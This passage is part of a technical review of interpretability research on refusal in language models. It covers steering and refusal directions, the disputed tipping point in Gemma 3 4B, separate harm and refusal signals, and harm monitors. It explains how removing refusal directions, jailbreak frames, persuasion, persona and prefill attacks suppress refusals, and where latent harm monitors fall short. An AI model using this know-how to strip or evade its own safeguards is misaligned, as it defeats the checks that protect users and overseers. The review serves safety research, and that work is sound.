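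When Wang and colleagues instead told the models to refuse everything, including a question about nuclear fission and fusion, even five directions did not reliably control the refusals. Removing them had little effect in Llama-3.1-8B, and in Qwen2.5-3B it also made the replies incoherent. A similar effect may have protected Llama-2's refusals when its system prompt was in place, but an instruction to refuse only harmful requests gave no such protection in the models Wang and colleagues tested.

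Refusals of harmless requests may also involve more than one direction. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) finds that activations for these refusals vary along substantially more directions than activations for refusals of harmful requests, so removing one direction may leave part of the refusal signal in place.

### Eleven kinds of refusal, one control

Models decline requests for many reasons besides harm. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* computed a separate direction for each of eleven kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of requests with missing information and of questions that treat the model as a person. The paper compared them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Typical values were between 0.4 and 0.6, and some pairs were nearly at right angles.

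Yet steering along almost any of the eleven directions had the same effect. The test set had 200 prompts, half harmful and half harmless, and the unsteered models refused half of each group. Steering along any of ten directions made three models refuse at least 88% of the harmful prompts and 85% of the harmless ones. The eleventh direction, for incomplete requests, had a weaker effect in Llama and almost none in Qwen. The wording of the refusals did depend on the direction. Steering along the direction for questions that treat the model as a person produced replies about not being human, while safety directions produced replies about harm and the law.

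Part of this similarity comes from the choice of steering strength. At these strengths the models refused nearly everything, so the directions would look alike even if they worked through different mechanisms. At lower strengths the directions differ, as the steeper curves for safety refusals showed.

Results varied much more when the directions were removed. In Gemma, removing any single direction stopped at most 14% of the refusals of harmful prompts. In Qwen, the figures ranged from 1% to 74%. But removing a direction computed from a mixture of all eleven kinds of prompt stopped 81% in Gemma, 87% in Qwen and 70% in Llama. Arditi and colleagues had suppressed refusal in the same Qwen and Llama models with one direction, computed from four collections of harmful requests, so the choice of prompts and layer seems to matter a lot.

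### How many directions can share one control

A two-dimensional example shows how adding almost any direction can cause refusal even though removing most of them has little effect. Suppose an activation has two numbers, and the model refuses when the first exceeds 1, while the second affects only the refusal's wording. Take a safety direction, (0.8, 0.6), and a missing-information direction, (0.8, −0.6), both of length 1. Their cosine similarity is 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.28, so they point in clearly different directions.

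Adding α times either direction raises the first number by 0.8α, so a harmless request at (0, 0) reaches the threshold at α = 1.25 with either one. The second number is then 0.75 for one direction and −0.75 for the other, which changes the wording of the refusal but not whether the model refuses.

Now take a harmful request at (4, 0) and remove the safety direction. The request's projection onto that direction is 3.2, so what remains is

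(4, 0) − 3.2 × (0.8, 0.6) = (1.44, −1.92)

The first number is still above 1, so the model still refuses. For a milder request at (2, 0), the first number drops to 0.72, and the model answers. The average of the two directions is (0.8, 0), which points along the first axis, so removing it reduces the first number to zero for both requests. The eleven-direction experiment showed the same pattern, with the mixed direction working much better than most of the single ones. This example also shows why removing several directions can work better than removing one, even when a single number controls refusal.

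A single control can also have several causes. If the model refuses when the sum of the two numbers exceeds 1, each number contributes independently, but there is only one threshold, on their total. If the model instead refuses when either number exceeds 1 by itself, there are two separate switches. Raising both numbers to 0.6 would distinguish these cases, because the model would then refuse only if the threshold applies to the sum.

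Refusal has a single control at the model's output almost by definition, because the refusal margin is one number. The claim is interesting only if the signals for different kinds of refusal merge before the output. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) give evidence that they do in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*. They compared refusals of harmful requests with refusals of questions the model cannot answer, such as a question about an invented person. To rule out differences in topic and phrasing, they built 213 sets of four closely matched prompts, made up of a harmful request, an unanswerable question and an answerable version of each.

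In six models, the two refusal directions were most similar between a quarter and half of the way through the network, with a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79. Each had a component of 0.92 to 0.95 along a shared direction and 0.32 to 0.39 at right angles to it, which in the terms of the example makes them roughly (0.93, 0.35) and (0.93, −0.35). A signal specific to unanswerable questions became clear only in the last layers. Son and colleagues conclude that refusal is determined first and the reason for it later.

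The two kinds of refusal differ despite the part they share. A probe trained on safety refusals classified 80% to 86% of the knowledge prompts correctly, but one trained on knowledge refusals classified only 58% to 63% of the safety prompts correctly, where guessing gives 50%. A threshold fitted to one kind of refusal may therefore be wrong for another.

Training may explain why one direction has so much control over refusal. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, studied only one small open model, OLMo-2 1B (1 billion parameters), and linked its narrow refusal signal to training examples whose refusals begin in repetitive ways. More varied openings could spread the signal over more directions and make refusal harder to remove. Most of Qwen2.5-7B's refusals opened with "I'm sorry, but I", which may partly explain why one direction controls them so easily.

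### Which components carry the steering effect

Cheng and colleagues traced how a steering vector produces refusal or compliance in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B. They estimated how much each connection between components contributed to the change in the next token's score. Between 8% and 11% of the connections from the steering layer onwards reproduced 85% of the effect.

In Gemma and Llama, they also compared vectors from three methods, one of them difference-in-means. The cosine similarity between these vectors was only 0.10 to 0.42, but the connections they relied on overlapped by about 90% or more. The set of connections found for one vector also worked for the others, whereas a random set twice as large reproduced less than 10% of the effect. This supports a shared control more strongly than similar refusal rates do, because it shows that different directions act through the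 same parts of the network. All three vectors were applied at the same layer, so the comparison does not cover directions that act at different depths.

Those parts include attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. A head's attention scores determine how much it copies from each earlier token, and its values are what it copies. The other main components are multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each token's activation separately. Cheng and colleagues blocked the vector's influence on each of these in turn and measured how much of the steering effect disappeared.

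| Influence blocked | Average loss of steering effect |
|---|---|
| All effects on attention scores | 9% |
| All effects on attention values | 64% |
| Direct effect on attention values | 47% |
| Direct effect on MLPs | 45% |

Steering thus works mainly by changing what the heads copy and what the MLPs compute, and hardly at all by changing which tokens the heads attend to, so it does not need a sudden shift of attention. When attention scores are fixed, a head's output is a weighted sum of its values and, apart from a rescaling step, changes in proportion to the input. An abrupt response to steering is more likely to come from the MLPs, because their units can stay nearly inactive until the input passes some level. Cheng and colleagues did not examine the MLPs closely, and they measured the losses in the table at a fixed steering strength, so the losses don't show how the effect changes as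 steering gets stronger.

Arditi and colleagues studied a meaningless string of text that made Qwen 1.8B comply when appended to a harmful request. The string reduced the projection onto the refusal direction almost to the level of harmless requests. The eight attention heads that normally contributed most to that direction shifted their attention from the request to the string. They tested only one string on one model, but the result means that even if refusal changes smoothly under steering, it could still change abruptly with wording, because wording can change attention scores that steering barely affects.

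## The steering experiment that reported a tipping point

One experiment found what looks like a switch, even though steering acts mostly through components that could respond smoothly. Mann, Caspary and colleagues ran it as a project of Arcadia Impact's research group and reported it in *Refusal Is More Than A Single Direction* (2025). They steered Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, along a direction for harmfulness as it responded to a question about baking cookies. The model answered at a steering strength of 2.70 and refused at 2.71. The researchers call this a tipping point and argue that a model refuses once the harm it perceives exceeds a threshold. This is the most direct claim of an abrupt internal threshold for refusal.

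### A direction for harmfulness

Mann and colleagues started with harmful requests from StrongReject, a public test set, and harmless requests that the chatbot Grok 3 wrote. They placed both kinds inside the same jailbreak frames, so the frame could not distinguish them. One frame, DeepInception, surrounds a request with layers of fiction, and the other, ReNeLLM, rewords it in a roundabout way. Gemma refused 67% of the harmful prompts in DeepInception and 53% in ReNeLLM. This left three groups to compare: harmless prompts, harmful prompts that the model refused, and harmful prompts that it did not refuse.

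To find the direction, they used Fisher's linear discriminant. Unlike a difference-in-means direction, it also takes into account how much the activations vary within each group:

ψ = S⁻¹(μ_harm − μ_benign)

Here μ_harm and μ_benign are the two average activations, and S measures the variation within the groups. In the earlier example, the difference between the averages was (3, 4). Suppose the first number has a variance of 4 within each group and the second a variance of 1, and the two vary independently. Fisher's direction is then (3/4, 4/1) = (0.75, 4). It gives more weight to the second number, which separates the groups more cleanly.

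Mann and colleagues compared ψ with two other directions. The "pure harm" direction ran from the benign prompts to the harmful prompts that the model did not refuse, and the refusal direction ran from the unrefused harmful prompts to the refused ones. Averaged over layers, ψ had a cosine similarity of 0.91 with the pure harm direction and 0.46 with the refusal direction. They conclude that ψ tracks harmfulness and that refusal is distinct from harmfulness.

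Part of the 0.91 comes from the way they built the directions. Both harm directions subtract the same benign average, and the harmful average already includes the prompts that the model did not refuse. For plain differences between averages, with 67% of harmful prompts refused,

harmfulness = pure harm + 0.67 × refusal

If the three groups' averages were all equally far apart, the two harmful groups would be no closer to each other than to the benign group, yet harmfulness would still have a similarity of 0.76 with pure harm and 0.19 with refusal. The reported values, 0.91 and 0.46, are both higher, so they provide some information, though less than the 0.91 seems to provide. By the same arithmetic, the reported values mean that pure harm and refusal are almost at right angles. This is better evidence that the two differ than the 0.46 is, although averaging over layers and Fisher's correction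 make the calculation approximate.

The direction has another weakness in the last layer, where Mann and colleagues plotted their main results. They projected the activation at the final token of each prompt onto ψ and found benign prompts at the low end, unrefused harmful prompts in the middle and refused ones at the top. But by the last layer, the model has finished its computation and is about to choose the first token of its reply. Since it refuses more than half of the harmful prompts, a direction that separates harmful from benign prompts in that layer may partly reflect the refusal the model is about to write.

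### Why a binary search always finds an edge

To locate the tipping point, Mann and colleagues began with two steering strengths, one where the model answered and one where it refused. They tested a value in between, kept the part of the range that still had an answer at one end and a refusal at the other, and repeated this until the ends were about 0.0001 apart. If the first range is 4 units wide, halving it 16 times is enough. They report that they could narrow the range as far as they liked without seeing intermediate behaviour.

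Each step of this kind of search halves the range, and each reply gets one of two labels, so the search always ends with two values that are very close together but whose replies have different labels.

If the response were very gentle, with the refusal margin rising by only 0.5 for each unit of α and crossing zero at 2.705, the refusal rate at a temperature of 1 would take 8.8 units of α to climb from 10% to 90%. The chance of refusal would be 49.9% at 2.70 and 50.1% at 2.71. Greedy decoding would still answer at 2.70 and refuse at 2.71. A search could locate that boundary to any number of decimal places, and it would return the same value if the margin rose a thousand times faster but crossed zero at the same point.

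Mann and colleagues do not state whether they used greedy decoding or sampling. With sampling, the labels near the boundary would depend partly on chance. The search would still return a number, but a different one each time. Widely scattered results from twenty searches on one prompt would indicate a gentle slope, but Mann and colleagues report no such repeats.

The yes-or-no labels also cannot record intermediate behaviour. Mann and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I cannot provide", and found few errors when they checked 100 replies. But the label "not refused" can cover many kinds of reply. When they steered in the opposite direction, subtracting enough of ψ during a request for bomb-making instructions, Gemma stopped refusing but often wrote incoherent or contradictory text, and in some trials it wrote about audio cables.

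In another of their experiments, the effect of steering looks gradual. They kept only the largest entries of ψ, set the rest to zero and steered with the result. Keeping even one entry changed the probability of refusal slightly, and the effect grew as they kept more, levelling off after a few hundred. This differs from raising α, but it shows that weaker versions of the same intervention can have partial effects.

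### One threshold or many

If ψ has length 1, adding αψ raises an activation's projection onto ψ by α. Suppose all prompts share one threshold, at a projection of 5. A prompt that starts at 2.3 then needs α = 2.7 to reach it, and one that starts at 4 needs α = 1. The steering strength α needed to reach the threshold therefore varies from prompt to prompt, even though the threshold is the same.

Mann and colleagues use this to explain why the strength they needed "varies greatly between prompts". They add that every prompt they tested tipped at nearly the same projection, but they don't say how many prompts they tested or how much the projection still varied.

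A constant threshold is hard to reconcile with Mann and colleagues' own histograms. The model should refuse every prompt above such a threshold and answer every prompt below it, so refused and answered prompts should not overlap. They did overlap with ReNeLLM, though DeepInception separated them more clearly. Mann and colleagues also write that jailbreaks push perceived harm below "that prompt's tipping point", which implies that each prompt has its own. The threshold might be constant at the layer where they steered but blurred by the final layer. Or other signals might contribute to the refusal margin, so that some prompts need more perceived harm than others to be refused. Plotting each prompt's boundary strength against its unsteered projection would help distinguish these explanations. If the threshold is constant at the steered layer, the plot should be a straight line on which each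 extra unit of projection lowers the required α by one.

Variation in the required steering strength is weak evidence for a harm threshold. Taimeskhanov and colleagues analysed a simplified language model that has no gates or thresholds, and the strength at which a token's probability peaks still depends on the context.

Another example counts against a single cut-off. Mann and colleagues asked Gemma to describe its mental state in five emojis while they increased the steering. The emojis became gloomier, and eventually the model declined, saying it was an AI without mental states. Beside each reply is a number that they do not explain. The model declined at 29.2, 30.9 and 36.5, but produced emojis at 39.7 and 39.9. Whether the number is a steering strength or a projection, no single value separates the answers from the refusals.

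### Can a gated activation function cause a step?

Mann and colleagues suggest that the abruptness comes from gated activation functions, which they describe as ignoring changes in the input until it exceeds some minimum. They cite Shazeer's 2020 paper *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, which compared several such functions. Gemma's MLPs use one of them, GEGLU:

GEGLU(x) = GELU(xW) ⊗ xV

Here x is the activation, W and V are tables of learned weights, and ⊗ multiplies two lists number by number. Each unit in the MLP therefore computes two weighted sums of the activation, g and u, and outputs GELU(g) × u. The first sum acts as a gate on the second. GELU multiplies its input by the probability that a random draw from a standard bell curve falls below that input, which gives these values:

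| g | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU(g) | −0.00 | −0.05 | −0.16 | 0 | 0.84 | 1.95 | 3.00 |

The gate is nearly closed at −2 and nearly fully open at 2, and it opens gradually in between. The slope of GELU never exceeds about 1.13, so raising g by 0.01 changes GELU(g) by at most 0.0113. As Mann and colleagues propose, a unit like this responds weakly to steering until g approaches zero and more strongly afterwards, but the response changes gradually, without a jump.

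If each unit of α raises g by 1, the gate takes about 4 units of α to open, which is 400 times the gap between 2.70 and 2.71. Larger weights would shorten this range. Many gates opening in parallel would have a larger combined effect, making the refusal curve steeper, but they would open over the same range as one gate. Gates in successive layers could narrow the range, because each can magnify the difference it receives from the one before. Gemma 3 4B has 34 layers, and if every gate doubled the difference, nine in a row would magnify it 512 times.

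So gated units could produce a narrow step if training had arranged them that way. Mann and colleagues did not look for such a chain or switch off any units to see whether the tipping point disappeared. They list GPT-Neo, an older open model, among those on which they replicated their findings, but they give no tipping-point figures for it. GPT-Neo's MLPs use GELU without the second, multiplying sum, so a tipping point there would have to come from something other than gating in Shazeer's sense.

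They do report that the projection of refused prompts often jumps in the final layers. This could be a sign of this kind of magnification, or it could reflect activations getting larger. In *Time in the Residual Stream*, Gupta and Shenk (2026) studied how seven models represent durations and found that activation vectors became 10 to 100 times longer between the early and late layers. A projection can grow by the same factor even if the activation's direction never changes. Dividing each projection by the length of the activation would remove this effect.

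Two other mechanisms could produce a narrow step without a special set of gates. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) reports that activations fall into separate regions, or basins. In its maps of activations for text in English and two languages with other scripts, each language occupied its own basin, and English had the largest. If later layers pull an activation back towards the middle of its basin, a push has little effect until it is large enough to carry the activation over the edge. The paper also maps the regions around replies to one benign and one harmful request, but its steering experiments concern switches between languages, so a basin for refusal remains a conjecture.

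The other possibility is that a small part of the steering vector causes most of the effect. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) measured how strongly a model's behaviour curves in response to small changes in the steering vector. Along a few "sharp" directions, tiny changes caused large, erratic swings that differed from input to input. The components along these directions made up 1% to 5% of the squared length of ordinary difference-in-means vectors, or roughly 10% to 22% of their length. Steering along these directions alone often moved behaviour the wrong way. A flip between 2.70 and 2.71 might come from a component like this, and would then reveal little about harm. Mann and colleagues could test this by removing the sharp part of ψ and repeating the search.

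### Refusal rates over a range of strengths

Several experiments have measured refusal rates at a series of steering strengths instead of searching for a boundary. *Genesis Steering* (2026) compared six steering vectors in Llama-3.1-8B on 100 prompts from OR-Bench, the collection of harmless but alarming requests. With the most effective vector, the model refused 22% of the prompts at α = 2, 59% at 4, 99% at 6 and 100% at 8. With the least effective, it refused 22%, 35%, 70% and 92% at the same strengths. Both rates rose over several units of α. *EmoRSS* (2026), a paper on over-refusal of emotional messages, also found that refusals of benign requests rose steadily with steering strength and fell when the steering was reversed.

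The fullest set of curves comes from the experiment on eleven kinds of refusal by Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*. They scaled all the directions to the same length, so the strengths are comparable. In Gemma 2 9B, the over-refusal rates for four of the directions were:

| Kind of refusal behind the direction | α = 10 | α = 30 | α = 60 | α = 100 |
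|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unqualified professional advice | 29% | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Help with crimes | 22% | 66% | 100% | 100% |
| Requests beyond the model's abilities | 22% | 38% | 69% | 96% |
| Incomplete requests | 20% | 38% | 47% | 88% |

Linear interpolation puts the 50% threshold at about α = 18 for the advice direction and 63 for the incomplete-request direction. The incomplete-request curve looks roughly like the advice curve stretched horizontally by a factor of 3.5. A shared control would produce this pattern if the advice direction affected it 3.5 times as strongly as the incomplete-request direction. But with only four points per curve, other explanations would fit equally well.

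The bottom of these curves is unreliable. Joad and colleagues state that every curve starts at 50% because of how they chose the test prompts. Yet over-refusal in Gemma was 20% to 29% at α = 10, which would mean that a push towards refusal first made refusal rarer. They also report refusal rates of 44% and 26% for Llama 3 8B with no steering. They do not explain the difference.

The Llama results do have finer steps. Along the crime direction, the refusal rate for harmful prompts rose from 44% to 45%, 46%, 53% and 60% as α increased from 0 to 1 in quarter steps, and it reached 100% at α = 2.5. When Son and colleagues added their refusal directions, refusals increased most in Llama, moderately in Qwen and least in Gemma, the family that Mann and colleagues mainly studied.

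These curves are averages over many prompts, so responses to individual prompts could still switch abruptly. The curves also show that no single steering strength is the tipping point, even for a given model and direction.

### When stronger steering produces fewer refusals

Steering a model harder towards refusal can eventually make it refuse less. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) steered two small Qwen3 models towards refusal along one feature linked to it. The feature came from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions, or features, from a large dictionary. For harmful requests, the refusal rate rose with the steering strength α, peaked at α between about 0.3 and 0.5, and then fell almost to zero. The peak was 90% to 95% in the 4-billion-parameter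 model and 40% to 77% in the 1.7-billion-parameter one, depending on the test set.

They attribute the fall to steering so strong that it disrupts the model's reasoning. This is plausible because they counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", so a garbled reply would not count. Steering along a random feature had the same effect, cutting the 4-billion-parameter model's refusal rate from 76% to 1% on one set of harmful requests. The right-hand side of the curve therefore probably reflects a loss of coherent text more than a return to compliance.

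In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of scoring by comparing a keyword classifier with an independent judge on 160 steered replies, half of which the judge considered refusals. The classifier found only 57.5% of the refusals, and most of those it missed didn't use a standard phrase. It agreed with the judge on 60% of replies at α = 10 and on 50% at α = 20, which is no better than guessing. Keywords work better on unsteered replies. Joad and colleagues found that keywords agreed with human annotators on 90% of such answers to XSTest, and the classifier they used instead agreed on 96%.

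Refusals declined at high strengths even when measured with the better classifier. When Joad and colleagues steered Llama with features linked to incomplete requests, refusals of harmful prompts fell from 97% to 92% and then 77% over the last three strengths they tried. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025), a study of 50 behaviours, also found upside-down U curves for behaviours other than refusal. Peng, Rong and colleagues (2027) report in *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* that when they steered against refusal, an internal refusal score sometimes fell at first and then rose as steering grew stronger.

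The theory of Taimeskhanov and colleagues predicts such a peak even if the model does not break down. As α rises, most tokens become more likely up to a point and then less likely, while the few tokens that steering favours most keep becoming more likely. The token that opens a refusal could therefore be the most likely only over a middle range of strengths. Under greedy decoding, refusals would then begin at one exact strength and end at another, even though the probabilities change smoothly. A binary search would find whichever of these boundaries lay between its starting values.

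Khan and colleagues avoid some of these problems by defining a feature's threshold as the smallest steering strength on a fixed grid that raises the refusal rate by 10 percentage points over 100 prompts. In Gemma 2 2B, with a dictionary of 65,000 features, 11% of the features they selected never produced such a rise. When they required a rise of 20 points, the share increased to 30%. Some features therefore make refusal modestly more common without ever switching it on. But this threshold only marks where an effect becomes visible, and doesn't measure how steeply the refusal rate rises afterwards.

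### Telling a step from a slope

The most direct measurement would be to ask the same cookie question at evenly spaced steering strengths on both sides of the boundary, such as every 0.1 from 2.2 to 3.2, and record the refusal margin at each. Decoding cannot make changes in this margin look more abrupt than they are. Successive margins of −0.10, −0.05, 0.05 and 0.10 would indicate a slope, while a jump such as −4.1, −4.0, 4.0 and 4.1 would indicate a step. If the answer and the refusal begin with the same words, the relevant margin is the one at the first token where they differ.

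Sampling replies can give a similar answer but takes more work. A researcher could draw 100 replies to one prompt at each of ten strengths, then fit an S-shaped curve to estimate the threshold and the 10% to 90% width. Near 50%, a rate based on 100 replies has a standard error of 5 percentage points. *Genesis Steering* had the same precision but used 100 different prompts, so its curves cannot separate the width for one prompt from the spread between prompts. Repeating the test at another temperature would also help. If the margin changes linearly with α, doubling the temperature doubles the width. If the margin jumps, the jump stays at the same α, but the rates on either side move closer to 50%.

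A single fitted slope would not be enough. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026), which compares the effect of steering in chat and in agents, found that responses were not proportional to steering strength. This makes the slope depend on which strengths the researcher includes, and the slope becomes useless once behaviour reaches its maximum. The paper instead measures how far one curve is shifted sideways from another. For refusal, it would also make sense to compare several curve shapes, as Gupta and Shenk did when they tested a logarithmic curve for time against four alternatives, including an S-shaped curve and one made of straight segments.

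If the margin does jump, the next step would be to find the layer responsible. Runs at α = 2.70 and 2.71 start with activations that differ by only 0.01ψ, and a researcher could track that difference through the later layers up to the end of the prompt. Runs at 2.69 and 2.70 provide a comparison, because the model answers in both. A smooth network would magnify the two differences by about the same amount, while a chain of gates or the edge of a basin would magnify the difference between 2.70 and 2.71 far more. The researcher could then look for the switch at the layer where the sizes of the two differences diverge.

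## Separate signals for harm and refusal, and which one jailbreaks change

Mann and colleagues' harm threshold makes sense only if a model represents how harmful a request is separately from whether it is about to refuse. If the two were a single signal, it would be circular to say that a model refuses once perceived harm passes a threshold. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave the best-known evidence for two signals in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They also found that some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal but leave the harm signal largely in place, which a simple harm threshold cannot explain.

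### Two places to read a prompt

Chat software wraps each request in a template, a fixed set of tokens that marks where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. The model could have processed the whole request by its last token, before reaching the template tokens that follow. But when Zhao and colleagues removed those template tokens, models refused harmful requests much less often, so some of the processing behind refusal seemed to happen between the last token of the request and the last token of the template.

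The researchers used the model's mistakes to find out what the activations at each position track. They computed one average of the activations for harmful requests that the model refused and another for harmless requests that it answered, then checked which average the misjudged requests were closer to. At the last request token, harmful requests that the model had answered were closer to the harmful average, and harmless requests that it had refused were closer to the harmless average. At the last template token, both results reversed. The activations therefore group by whether the request is harmful at the end of the request, and by whether the model will refuse at the end of the template.

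Zhao and colleagues took a harm direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between them was only about 0.1, an angle of 84 degrees. The similarity depends on the layer. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Llama-3.1-8B the two directions are most alike around layer 12 and nearly at right angles in the late layers.

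Low similarity between the harm and refusal directions is not enough to show that the signals are separate, because a model could store the same information along different directions at different tokens. Refusal rates can't distinguish the two signals either, since adding either direction makes models refuse harmless requests.

### The reply inversion task

Zhao and colleagues needed a test in which more perceived harm and more refusal would lead to different answers. They followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. "No" is the kind of word that refusals contain, but here it means that the request is harmless. Zhao and colleagues illustrate the results with a cake and a bomb:

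| Request | No steering | Steering with the harm direction | Steering with the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No (direction added) |
| Making a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No (direction added) |

Adding the harm direction made the model answer that making a cake could cause harm. With the refusal direction added, it still answered "No", but that is weak evidence by itself, since a push towards refusal words would produce "No" whether or not the model represented cakes as harmful. The bomb is a better test because, if the refusal direction represented harm, adding it should have made "Certainly" even more likely. Instead, the answer changed to "No".

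The refusal direction therefore seems to promote refusal-like words, even when they make the answer nonsensical. When a reader objected that answering "No" is different from declining to answer, Zhao and colleagues agreed that the direction may work in this shallow way.

Evidence for the harm direction is less consistent across models. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* repeated the inversion test, and steering along the harm direction flipped 33% of answers in Qwen2.5-14B and 23% in Llama-3.1-8B. But in a stricter version that compared the harm direction with a random direction of the same length, the harm direction flipped none of Llama's answers and pushed them slightly towards "safe".

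### What a harm reading measures

Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested the two positions in fifteen open models. Their main test used requests that one model refused and another answered. If model A's harm reading ranks the requests A refused above those model B refused 60% of the time, and B's reading ranks requests in the same way, then B's reading must rank the requests B refused higher 40% of the time. The two figures add up to 100% for any shared ranking, but to more than 100% if each reading follows its own model's refusals.

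For comparison, a direct measure of each model's chance of opening with a refusal was 1.45 to 1.49. Readings from the end of the request were largely independent of the model's own refusals, while readings from the end of the template varied with them. This confirms the split that Zhao and colleagues reported.

The harm reading was much less useful as a detector. Zhao and colleagues built one, called Latent Guard, from the activations at the end of the request. They report that it was right on 75% of the persuasion jailbreaks that worked on the model Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier. All those prompts were harmful, so the figures don't measure false alarms.

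Mishra and colleagues controlled for false alarms by setting each detector to flag exactly as many harmless prompts as the model refused. On reworded prompts, detectors that read activations at the end of the request caught fewer harmful prompts than the model refused, and they did badly on persuasion. In all fifteen models, a classifier that used only counts of words and word pairs ranked prompts by harmfulness better than the original Latent Guard. More flexible probes on the same activations did about as well as classifiers that saw only the text.

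Readings from the end of the template identified 44% of harmful prompts, compared with 32% for the model's refusals. Part of this gap arose because the keyword check missed some refusals.

The harm signal is therefore separate from refusal, but it may reflect little more than the request's wording. If so, a signal that stays high after a jailbreak may not show that the model still treats the request as harmful. When the harmful words are still in the prompt, the output of a probe that tracks words will stay high even if the model has come to treat the request as fiction.

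### Two explanations of a successful jailbreak

Mann and colleagues argue that a jailbreak lowers perceived harm below the refusal threshold (the reduced-harm explanation). Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery also found lower harm signals under jailbreaks, in experiments described below. Zhao and colleagues argue that under some jailbreaks the model still detects the harm, but detecting it no longer leads to a refusal (the broken-link explanation).

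If jailbreaks work by reducing the model's harm signal, a harm probe should read lower on successful jailbreaks than on either plain harmful requests or failed jailbreaks, and restoring the signal should bring back the refusal. If they instead break the link between the harm signal and refusal, the probe should stay about as high as it is for plain requests that the model refuses, while the refusal signal drops.

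A partial fall in the harm signal is harder to interpret. Suppose harmless requests average 0 on the harm direction, plain harmful requests average 5, and the model refuses above 3. If a jailbreak lowers a request from 5 to 2.8, a probe with its cut-off halfway between the averages, at 2.5, still classifies the request as harmful, but the request is now below the refusal threshold. The probe's classification therefore does not rule out the explanation that the jailbreak works by reducing perceived harm.

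Testing plain requests with the same harm reading would show whether the jailbreak only reduced perceived harm. If the model refuses plain requests at 2.8, the jailbreak must have changed something else. On a plot of refusal rate against perceived harm, reducing perceived harm moves a request left along the curve, while breaking the link between harm and refusal moves the curve to the right. In Rodríguez and colleagues' experiment, access to software tools moved the curve to the right. None of the jailbreak experiments below directly compares jailbroken and plain requests with the same harm reading.

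### Evidence for reduced harm

Mann and colleagues compared the harm score of each request on its own with its score inside a fictional frame. Requests that the model still refused generally scored higher inside the frame, and those it did not refuse scored lower. This is what we would expect if jailbreaks weaken the harm signal, but the scores came from the final input token, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations track the reply the model is about to give. A jailbreak that instead broke the link between harm and refusal would also lower a refusal signal at that token, so the results fit both explanations.

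Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, measured activations at the end of the instruction. They tested 26 types of jailbreak on 352 harmful requests, mostly in four models that are easy to jailbreak. To find a harm direction, they paired each harmful question with a harmless rewrite that kept most of its words, so the direction depends less on vocabulary. In most models, successful jailbreaks clearly lowered the activation's similarity to this direction. The drop was much smaller in MPT 7B.

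The size of the drop in the harm signal did not predict how often a jailbreak worked. In Qwen1.5 14B, one persona jailbreak succeeded about 96% of the time with only a small drop. If a lower harm signal fully explained why jailbreaks work, the types that lowered it most should have succeeded most often, unless they started from very different distances above the threshold.

Ball and colleagues also intervened on the activations. They averaged the shift that each type of jailbreak caused and subtracted this jailbreak vector while the model processed successful jailbreaks, including those of other types. In a second version, they first removed the vector's component along the harm direction. The figures below are the shares of jailbreaks that still worked, starting from 100%:

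| Model | Random vector subtracted | Jailbreak vector without harm component | Full jailbreak vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 66% | 48% | 2% |
| Vicuna 7B | 57% | 40% | 2% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 61% | 30% | 0% |
| MPT 7B | 71% | 7% | 5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 80% | 58% | 0% |

In every model except MPT, removing the harm component took away much of the vector's effect, so lowering that component seems to matter. But what remained still worked better than a random vector, so different types of jailbreak also share something else. Ball and colleagues conclude that lowering the harm component is central but is not the only mechanism.

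Their harm direction might contain some refusal. They validated it by showing that adding it makes models refuse harmless questions, but adding Zhao and colleagues' refusal direction does this too. Because activations near the end of the prompt can already reflect the decision to refuse, they repeated the analysis with a direction averaged over all tokens of the instruction. The jailbreaks still lowered the harm signal, but by less in every model except MPT, so part of the original drop may have been a drop in refusal.

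### Evidence for a broken link

Zhao and colleagues gave each jailbreak prompt two scores. The harm score measured how close its activations at the end of the request were to the average for harmful or harmless requests. The refusal score measured how close its activations at the end of the template were to the average for refused or answered requests. Refusal scores were low overall, but harm scores stayed high for some types of jailbreak. Persuasion on Qwen2 is one case, since Latent Guard detected 75% of those prompts, though Mishra and colleagues' results make it doubtful that this holds for other models. Zhao and colleagues also found that training models further to accept harmful requests eliminated refusals but left the harm signal largely unchanged.

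Kwon reports the clearest separation between the harm and refusal signals, using prefill attacks, which supply the beginning of the model's reply. On prompts where the attack worked, a harm probe scored between 0.91 and 0.98, as high as on refused prompts, while the score for refusal fell to chance. The result held across four models from three families.

Part of this is guaranteed because language models process text from left to right, so nothing that comes after a request can change the activations at the request's own tokens. An attack that acts only on the reply therefore cannot lower a harm signal read from the request. A weaker harm signal at the request can't be the cause of Kwon's result, but the model may still stop treating the material as harmful once it begins to answer.

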